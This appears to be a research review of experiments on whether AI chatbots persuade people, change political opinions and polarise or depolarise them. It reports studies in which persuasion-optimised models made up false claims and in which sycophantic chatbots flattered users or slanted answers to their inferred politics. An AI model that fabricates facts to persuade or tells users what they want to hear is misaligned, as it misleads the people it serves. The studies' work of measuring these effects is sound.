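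Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same warning along with true information about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28 percent:

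(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 0.28

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 40 percent. The warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned their belief altogether from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. But the warning only weakened persuasion and did not cause backfire, because even those who read the stronger warning moved well towards ChatGPT's position on average.

Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so nobody knows how far their answers would have drifted without a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for holding a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have expressed it less strongly the second time anyway. If this drift accounted for 0.2 points of the change in every group, the real effect of the conversation would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34 percent. Drift is unlikely to explain the whole 0.86-point change, as it would have to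 for the conversation to have backfired.

A general warning that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference to persuasion. People seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was on the other side rather than that it might be wrong. The loss of persuasion did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility towards the other party.

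In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue vigorously against a correction may end up more convinced of their original belief. In this experiment, people argued back more and were still persuaded, which suggests that arguing back may reduce a message's effect without reversing it.

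### Why people may be more open to an AI than to a person

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, found that people were more open to an opposing view when they believed it came from an AI. In each of four studies, participants all read the same message against their own position, but the researchers told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person or group.

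| Study | Participants | Topic | AI source | Human source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 457 | Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | Another participant |
| 1B | 449 | Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | An expert |
| 2 | 529 | Vaccination | Bard | A social media influencer |
| 3 | 665 | Gun control | PaLM 2 | An advocacy group |

Lu and colleagues report 2,116 participants in total, although the separate studies add up to 2,100. In the first three studies, people saw the AI as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than the other source. This held even when the other source was an expert, whom people rated 6.54 for persuasive intent, compared with 5.26 for ChatGPT. In studies 2 and 3, people also said they were more receptive to the opposing view and more willing to share the message when it came from an AI. In study 3, they felt warmer towards the other side, with an average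 rating of 40.5 when the source was an AI and 36.0 when it was an advocacy group.

In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala attributes AI's advantage over human sources to people's belief that it has no persuasive intent, has no inherent bias and can draw on a great deal of information. His findings are compatible with DiGiuseppe and Robison's because a warning that an AI favours the other party takes away some of the benefit it gets from seeming impartial. If politicians and the press persuade people that chatbots have taken sides, the advantage may shrink or disappear.

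The two papers also measured different outcomes, and people may welcome a message without being persuaded by it. Lu and colleagues mainly asked how receptive people felt, and describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured whether people changed their minds.

Other experiments suggest that labelling a message as AI-written does little to change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages shifted support for policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who thought a human had written the messages moved about one point further than people who knew an AI had, but the difference was not statistically significant.

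For conspiracy theories, an apparently human source may even be more persuasive. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* likewise concludes in its full title that chatbots succeed "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", though it also says that people may find it less embarrassing to be corrected by a machine because they do not expect it to judge them.

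### Which triggers have support?

Insult is the best-supported cause of backfire, but the evidence is narrow. Only Velez and Liu found that hostile AI-written arguments increased people's commitment to their views compared with an unrelated text, and the increase appeared twice on only one of their two measures. They tested insults only on views that people cared about deeply, so insults might not have this effect on views people care less about.

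The evidence that threatened values cause backfire is much weaker. The apparent cases in the defence-spending experiment largely disappear when compared with the neutral chatbot, and the design could not separate a threat to people's values from ordinary disagreement. The idea remains plausible, but testing it requires a larger experiment that varies the values while keeping the conclusion the same.

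Distrust of a chatbot clearly makes it less persuasive, but there is no good evidence that distrust usually causes backfire. In theory it could, if people took the chatbot's support for a claim as a sign that the claim was false. A warning about party bias does not seem to have had this effect on most people, perhaps because they could still judge ChatGPT's arguments on their merits.

The distance between a reader's view and the argument's position is, by itself, the least supported explanation for backfire. Velez and Liu's participants cared a great deal about the issue and were almost as far from the opposing position as the scale allowed. Under social judgment theory, an argument for that position would fall deep in their latitude of rejection (the range of positions they find unacceptable), yet a civil paragraph moved them half a point towards it.

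## Do chatbots that argue the other side bring opinions closer together?

A chatbot that argues against people's views usually moves them towards the position it argues for, by 1.5 to 26 points on a 100-point scale in the main experiments. This brings opposing groups closer together, unless the chatbot moves people who already held that position just as far or reaches many more of them. Most of the change fades within months, and people who come to agree more with their opponents do not reliably like them more.

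### When persuading opponents narrows the gap

In the minimum-wage example, opponents of an increase average 20 out of 100 and supporters average 80. Suppose a chatbot argues for the increase, and people who never talk to it keep their views. Then:

change in gap = (r_S × e_S) − (r_O × e_O)

Here r_S and r_O are the shares of supporters and opponents who talk to the chatbot, and e_S and e_O are the average number of points it moves them towards the increase. The gap narrows if the result is negative.

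If a chatbot raises opponents' support by 10 points and supporters' by 2, and everyone talks to it, the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 52. But if 60 percent of supporters and only 10 percent of opponents talk to it, average support rises by 1.2 points among supporters and 1.0 among opponents, so the gap grows by 0.2 points even though the chatbot is five times as persuasive with opponents. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them, so their results show how far each group moves but not how many people in each group would choose to talk to it.

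A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean that opinions have become more moderate. A chatbot that moved opponents from 20 to 70 and supporters from 80 to 85 would narrow the gap from 60 points to 15 by bringing opponents over to the supporters' side.

### Chatbots for rival candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters in three countries to talk to a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates. In the American experiment, about two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot and then placed themselves on the scale again. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and factual. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025),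 participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly keener on that candidate, but their stated likelihood of voting, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 among Trump supporters. The chatbots had no detectable effect on opponents' likelihood of voting. Campaigns therefore have a reason to send chatbots to their own supporters, which does the least to narrow the gap between the two sides.

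In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), before the 2025 national elections, opponents moved much further, by about 10 points. Across opponents and supporters, the average move was about 5 points towards each chatbot's candidate, so supporters cannot have moved much.

None of the three election experiments had a group that talked to a neutral chatbot. The soundest comparison is between people assigned to rival chatbots, who finished 2.9 points apart in the United States (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7) and about 10 points apart in Canada and Poland. These gaps show that the chatbots were persuasive, but not how much they won over opponents and how much they strengthened supporters' views. Researchers have to compare people's answers before and after the conversation to tell the two effects apart. Extreme answers drift towards the middle anyway, so the before-and-after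 comparison may overstate how much opponents moved and understate how much supporters did.

The same drift may explain the one apparent case of backfire. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot arguing for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki to avoid facts and evidence, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival. The researchers attribute to drift a similar pattern in Poland, where people who had said they were 100 percent likely to vote tended to give a lower figure afterwards.

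In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an anonymous referee objected that a two-point concession means little from someone who is completely on one side. The objection has some force, but a few people did change how they intended to vote. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one.

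More than a month later, 84 percent of the American participants answered a second survey. They had kept about a third of their immediate change in preference, or about a quarter if everyone who did not respond had gone back to their original view. These estimates come from relating each person's later change to their earlier one. A direct comparison of the two chatbots' groups gave a similar figure, 26 percent of the original difference between them, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

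### A ballot question with a control group

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, and this one did include a control group for people with strong views. The chatbot argued for legalisation with strong opponents and against it with strong supporters. With people who held less extreme views, it argued for a randomly chosen side.

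| Starting view | People | Comparison | Effect on support, out of 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot in favour, against control | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot opposed, against control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |
| Everyone else | 193 | Chatbot in favour, against chatbot opposed | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |

The gap between strong supporters and strong opponents shrank by about 20 points relative to the control group. This is the study's clearest evidence that opinions converge when a chatbot argues against both sides, and also evidence against backfire among people with extreme views. But the estimate for opponents is based on 99 people and has a wide margin of error. Few people build their political identity around psychedelics, so the result may not apply to abortion or immigration. The change was also fairly specific. Strong opponents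 became 7.6 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but their views on cannabis did not detectably change.

### Persuasion through facts, and the cost in accuracy

Much of the chatbots' effect in the election experiments depended on their use of facts. When the chatbots in Canada had to avoid facts and evidence, their effect fell from about 5 points to between 2 and 2.5. In Poland, it fell from about 5 points to 1.9 for one candidate and 0.4 for the other.

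Earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, help explain this. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. Waldron reports that the most effective instruction was to fill the argument with as many facts as possible. Size mattered too, though less. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points to its effect.

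The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26. Everyone else must therefore have moved by less than 16 points on average. For example, if half the participants had disagreed, the other half would have moved by about 6 points, and the gap between the two groups would have shrunk by about 20.

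The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to give more and more factual claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones. In the election experiments, most claims were accurate, but the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. If one side moves because it has accepted false claims, the two sides are closer together but the public is no better informed.

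### Chatbots against champion debaters

More recent models out-persuade expert humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared these models with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

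The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals that everyone would argue for, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Persuader | Effect compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
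| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

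Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, versus 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various human persuaders. Some opponents near the middle of the scale would probably have switched sides without any persuasion, so the 48 percent overstates the AI's effect. But the same drift would also affect people who talked to humans, so the difference of about 16.5 percentage points is good evidence that the AI was better at winning over opponents.

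The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who initially agreed less with the proposal. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. This fits the pattern of larger effects on opponents, though Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that people who already agree have less room to move.

Very little of the effect lasted. When 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One long conversation with a very persuasive AI can therefore bring opposing groups closer, but most of that effect fades within ten months.

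### Single messages, tailored messages and conversations

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether AI needs a conversation to persuade people. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the side each participant had taken in an earlier set of questions. Participants received one of the following:

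- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to their background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions meant to help them find their own reasons to change

The control groups read or chatted about board games.

Participants moved towards the opposing side by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100 in every condition except the motivational interview on immigration, which had no detectable effect. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

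The result for conversation may be compatible with the finding by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that conversations persuade 41 to 52 percent more than a static message, although the two seem to conflict. If a single message moves people by 3 points, that advantage would be only about 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues say that their experiments could not reliably detect differences of 1 to 1.5 points. Their conversations were also short and used GPT-4, an older model.

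The AI argued against the views of participants who had already taken a side, so their shifts should have brought opposing sides closer together. But more than a quarter of the participants in each experiment started out neutral, and persuading them in either direction moved them away from the middle. An average that includes them therefore measures how persuasive the messages were, not how much polarisation fell.

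### A chatbot that argues for the middle

A chatbot can try to move everyone towards the midpoint of the opinion scale instead of arguing for one side. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o in two experiments with Americans.

The first took place in December 2024 and asked 811 people about American support for Ukraine. The scale ran from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep the current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who chose 4 at the start, and measured polarisation as distance from the midpoint:

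polarisation = |opinion − 4|

A person who moves from 6 to 5 lowers their score from 2 to 1, but a person who changes sides by moving from 3 to 5 keeps a score of 1. Only about 0.5 percent of people changed sides.

After a conversation of up to six minutes, people who talked to the depolarising chatbot moved 0.39 points closer to the middle than people in the comparison group (standard error 0.07). The gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points, or 15 percent, while the gap in the comparison group did not change. Walter's abstract describes the reduction in polarisation as 20 percentage points, but 0.39 points is only 13 percent of the largest possible distance from the middle, 3 points. Most people in both groups gave the same answer before and after the conversation, so the average reflects larger movements by a minority.

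The comparison group makes this result harder to interpret. Walter calls that group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave them "with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The 0.39 points may therefore combine the effect of the depolarising chatbot with any hardening that the comparison chatbot caused. The results show little sign of hardening, since about the same share of people moved away from the middle in both groups. But by encouraging people to stick to their answers, the comparison chatbot may also have prevented some of the ordinary drift back towards the middle, which would make the depolarising chatbot look more effective than it was.

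The effect was still statistically significant an average of 29 days later, when 70 percent of participants took a follow-up survey. Walter ran this survey under another name, with a different layout and unrelated questions, so that people would not connect it with the experiment. This makes it unlikely that they were giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

The second experiment, in August 2025, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments. About 840 people said whether they wanted fewer immigrants to enter the United States each year. Some then talked to the chatbot, and others to a person from the opposite side, who would earn $1 for moving them towards the middle. The rest read the list, which Walter also gave to the chatbot and the human persuaders.

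The three methods did not differ significantly. People who read the text or talked to the chatbot ended up significantly closer to the middle than they had started. People who talked to a human moved less, and their shift was not significant. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most and felt it addressed their concerns best, but this did not make it more persuasive.

Walter concludes that all three methods reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points. However, the experiment had no comparison group that saw no arguments, so some of the change may be drift. People who answered 4, the midpoint, could not take part, so every participant had room to drift towards the middle. Even the human persuaders' average distance from the midpoint fell from 1.87 to 1.75 points, and they did not differ significantly from the people they were trying to persuade. Talking to an opponent may have moderated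 the persuaders' views, but drift could have produced the same change.

The chatbot in Walter's experiment only matched ordinary people, while the AI in the British experiments beat champion debaters. The fixed list of arguments is a likely reason. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more information than a person can, giving both the same information removes much of its advantage. Walter's experiment was also much smaller and could have missed a modest difference.

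Walter also found that participants moved less towards the middle in chatbot conversations that contained more arguments, by about 0.1 points per argument. This seems to contradict the evidence that more claims are more persuasive, but resistance may have led to the extra arguments, since stubborn participants may raise more objections and so receive more arguments in reply. The British experiments are better evidence on this point because the researchers deliberately limited how much the AI could write.

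Calling the midpoint "depolarised" is a judgement, because the midpoint can itself be a political position. On Ukraine, it was to continue existing policy, which has its own supporters and critics. Walter acknowledges that people rarely agree on which position counts as moderate, and uses the centre of the scale as a neutral reference point for lack of a better one.

### Why agreement and warmth come apart

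Several of these experiments also measured feelings about people on the other side. Argyle and colleagues measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to regard opponents as reasonable and deserving of respect. The table's figures for Lin and colleagues are differences between people who talked to rival chatbots.

| Experiment | Effect on opinions | Effect on feelings about others |
|---|---|---|
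| Argyle and colleagues, immigration | Towards the other side in three of four conditions | No detectable change in reciprocity |
| Argyle and colleagues, schools | Towards the other side in all four conditions | More reciprocity after conversations, but not after single messages |
| Walter, Ukraine | Towards the middle | Better understanding of opponents, but no more warmth or sense of shared morals |
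| Walter, immigration | Towards the middle | Sense of shared morals up 2.9 points out of 100 after talking to the chatbot, no clear change in warmth or understanding |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2.9 points | No detectable change in warmth towards either party |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 10.0 points | Warmer towards the chatbot's party, by 2.2 points (Liberals) or 3.9 points (Conservatives) |
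| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 9.9 points | Warmer towards the voters of the chatbot's candidate, by 4.5 or 5.1 points |

The effects on opinions are fairly consistent, but those on feelings are smaller and vary more. Different feelings changed in Walter's two experiments. In the second, participants could also share a dollar with someone from the opposing side, and they gave an average of 20 to 25 cents whichever method they experienced.

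The Canadian and Polish results look like the exception, but greater average warmth towards a party does not always mean less hostility. If a pro-Conservative chatbot makes Conservatives like their own party more and doesn't change anyone else's feelings, average warmth rises and so does affective polarisation. In Canada, the effect on feelings towards the Conservatives was larger among people who initially felt cold towards the party, which suggests that dislike did fall. The results for the Canadian Liberals and the two groups of Polish voters show no clear pattern of this kind.

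People can come to agree more with their opponents without liking them more, partly because judging a policy is different from judging its supporters. An opponent of a higher minimum wage may accept that an increase would eliminate fewer jobs than they feared and still think the people campaigning for it are smug. Political scientists disagree about how much of the hostility between American parties comes from policy disagreements and how much from group loyalty. Better arguments about policy will not remove the hostility that comes from loyalty.

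The content of the message also matters. Argyle and colleagues designed their messages to avoid mentioning which groups held which views, so participants learned nothing new about their opponents. The exception supports this explanation, because respect for opponents rose after the conversations about schools, many of which argued for tolerating different views. The Canadian and Polish chatbots praised one party's candidate, which may have also improved people's opinion of the party and its voters. The American chatbots did the same with no detectable effect, perhaps because feelings about the two parties were already firmly settled.

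The shift may also be too small to matter socially. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on the minimum wage still opposes the increase and has the same allies. They also cannot know that anyone on the other side has moved, so the disagreement may look as wide to them as before.

In earlier work by Argyle and her colleagues, an AI that helped people improve the tone of political conversations increased their respect for opponents without changing their positions on the issue. Kim and colleagues' chatbots similarly changed how warmly people felt, but not their opinions.

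## Can AI polarise people by agreeing with them?

Chatbots can make people's political views slightly more extreme by agreeing with them, but the evidence comes mainly from chatbots that researchers instructed to agree. Ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with their users, yet experiments have not found that they generally polarise people.

Polarisation through agreement does not require backfire, because the gap between two groups can also grow if each hears more and better arguments for what it already thinks. AI could contribute to this in three ways:

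- Deliberate pro-attitudinal messages: a campaign uses AI to write arguments for people who already support its cause.
- Sycophancy: a model tells users what they want to hear.
- Fitted answers: a chatbot infers a user's politics from earlier conversations and slants its answers to match, even when the user asks a neutral question.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example of sycophancy. A chatbot will probably encourage a user who suggests that films are getting longer, and will probably also encourage one who suggests that they are getting shorter. The paper attributes this partly to training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour.

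A sycophantic chatbot argues for a policy when talking to its supporters and against it when talking to its opponents, so it can make both groups' views more extreme. A campaign, by contrast, argues for only one side. Answers tailored to each user can also widen the gap between the groups.

### Chatbots instructed to agree

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate participants' views and another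 to question them. A third had no special instructions, and a fourth, the control, talked about owning dogs and cats.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot increased the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. A disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. A chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

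These effects are small. If supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage started at 80 and 20 out of 100 and each moved 2.68 points further towards their own end of the scale, the gap between them would grow from 60 points to about 65.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and tested whether people's attitudes became more extreme because the chatbot praised them or because it gave them one-sided facts. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or challenged what people said.

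People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade largely by supplying information, and it suggests that flattery does little to change opinions unless one-sided facts come with it. However, the difference could arise because the agreeable chatbot hardened attitudes, because the disagreeable one softened them, or both, so it does not show how much agreeable facts harden opinions on their own.

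People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they consistently preferred to talk to the agreeable ones. Someone who thinks a one-sided chatbot is neutral has little reason to look for the arguments it left out.

### Do AI-written messages persuade supporters most?

A campaign's messages widen the gap between the two sides if they persuade supporters more than opponents. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found some evidence of this in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025). In late 2022, they ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans. Some participants read messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in favour of a policy, and others read about an unrelated subject.

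| Policy | Effect of AI-written messages on support, out of 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ban on smoking in public | +3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) |
| Ban on assault weapons | +1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
| One of four others, such as a carbon tax or paid parental leave | +3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |

Messages written by ordinary people had similar effects in the two experiments that included them. But when the researchers combined those experiments, they found that the AI-written messages had a larger effect on people who already supported the policy. Each additional point of initial support added about 0.05 points to the effect (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08). Someone who started at 80 would therefore gain about 3 points more than someone who started at 20:

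0.05 × (80 − 20) = 3

Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Stanford GSB that this pattern suggests AI-written messages could increase polarisation.

There is good reason to doubt that the pattern is general. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not find the same pattern for human-written messages. They also did not find it for a third set of messages, which AI had written and people had picked from groups of five. This is stronger evidence, because if AI writing particularly appealed to supporters, those messages should have shown some sign of it.

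More recent experiments also suggest the opposite. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for a candidate moved the rival's supporters more than the candidate's own. The pattern Bai and colleagues found may be due to chance, the particular policies they chose, or the older models they used.

### What ordinary chatbots do

Sycophancy is common even when nobody asks for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In its experiments, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict. But sycophancy may affect people's political opinions differently from their views of their own behaviour.

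The main evidence against a polarising effect comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes or went straight to their final decision. The researchers measured polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other.

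The ordinary version of the chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3 percent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would increase polarisation.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, polarisation fell by less, but was not significantly higher than with no conversation. Sycophancy therefore did increase polarisation, but something else in the conversations reduced it by more. Conlon and Schwardmann think this was useful information. People who have already thought of reasons for their choice may learn more from a few opposing points than from many supporting ones. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers 0.12 standard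 deviations more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer.

This finding may not apply to political disputes. Few people have a settled view on how much of $3 to send to a stranger, but many have heard the main arguments about abortion for years and have friends who share their position. Only one of the 30 tasks asked directly about support for a policy, which would raise household incomes but cause inflation. Still, neither this study nor the one by Rathje and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot polarised people on average.

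The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether people want sycophancy. Participants in the political experiments preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, but those in the decision tasks found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could be true if people like a moderate amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models. They found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, and that there was no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

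### When a disagreeing chatbot gives way

A chatbot that starts by opposing a user may not keep doing so. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated their topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to argue against them. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had information about each participant, including age, occupation and opinions. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web.

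After the debate, the researchers asked the model to rate how much it agreed with the topic in light of the conversation. The table shows the average size of the changes in position on a 5-point scale, regardless of direction.

| Group | People analysed | Change in people's position | Change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 83 | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
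| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The model changed its position more than the people did, mostly towards theirs. On average, it ended up closer to neutral without switching sides. With the standard chatbot, the gap between the person's position and the model's roughly halved, from 3.46 points to 1.71.

People's own positions changed about as much in the control group as in the other two, so the chatbot did not cause most of the change. The figures don't include the direction of change, so they cannot show whether anyone's view hardened. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that personalisation made the model give way more, which is plausible, but the difference of 0.29 points is within the margin of error of about 0.34.

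Participants noticed only part of the change. With the standard chatbot, the gap they perceived shrank by 29 percent of the length of its scale, compared with 44 percent for the measured gap. A user could therefore think their view had held up in a tough debate when the chatbot had conceded much of the argument. That might increase their confidence over many conversations, but the experiment did not test this.

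### Agreeable in manner, opposed in substance

A chatbot can also flatter someone while arguing against them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The AI's Poker Face*, using spoken conversations between GPT-4o and people in Britain. The 616 participants rated feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far) before and after a conversation of about ten minutes. Two of the conditions, "not far enough" and "too far", are named after these positions on feminism, not the distance between the chatbot's view and the listener's.

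| Condition | What happened | Effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | The chatbot maintained that feminism had not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| "Too far" | The chatbot maintained that feminism had gone too far | +0.38 |
| Non-directive | The chatbot had no assigned position | −0.37 |
| Control | Participants recorded their own views, with no chatbot | |

The chatbot moved people towards its assigned position in both cases, though nobody had told it to persuade them. Even without an assigned position, it moved people in a feminist direction on average. If it had reinforced each person's existing view, people on the two sides would have moved apart.

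People's opinions moved closer together. In the "not far enough" condition, the chatbot's effect grew by 0.25 points for each point closer to the "too far" end that someone started. The gap between someone who started at 2 and someone who started at 8 would therefore end up 1.5 points smaller than without the conversation. The non-directive chatbot had a similar but weaker effect. In the "too far" condition, initial opinions made no reliable difference to the effect.

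Frantzi and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify conversations as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion or softened its challenges so much that they had little force. By this measure, 98 percent of non-directive conversations and 87 percent of the others were sycophantic. Sycophancy was associated with users feeling that the chatbot shared their views and finding it persuasive, but not with any detectable change in their opinions.

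This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions. The researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, and only about one conversation in ten lacked it, so there were few to compare against. The margin of error was about 0.5 points, larger than the effect of the "too far" chatbot. But together with the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, the result suggests that a chatbot's friendly manner affects how people feel about the conversation, while its arguments affect what they think about the issue.

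### Answers fitted to a user's politics

Some chatbots remember details about their users and use them in later conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT typically Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked it about other subjects in new conversations. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic one. They used only three accounts, so some of the differences may reflect normal variation in ChatGPT's answers.

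A stored detail about a user can also affect which sources a chatbot cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections using the same search results. The models cited more right-leaning sources when the stored memory described the user as a Republican or as distrustful of mainstream media. The memory about distrust also increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points.

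Those memories were invented, and real ones may contain less about politics. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy therefore tested the real accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterms (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Each account received the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), without knowing which answers had used memory.

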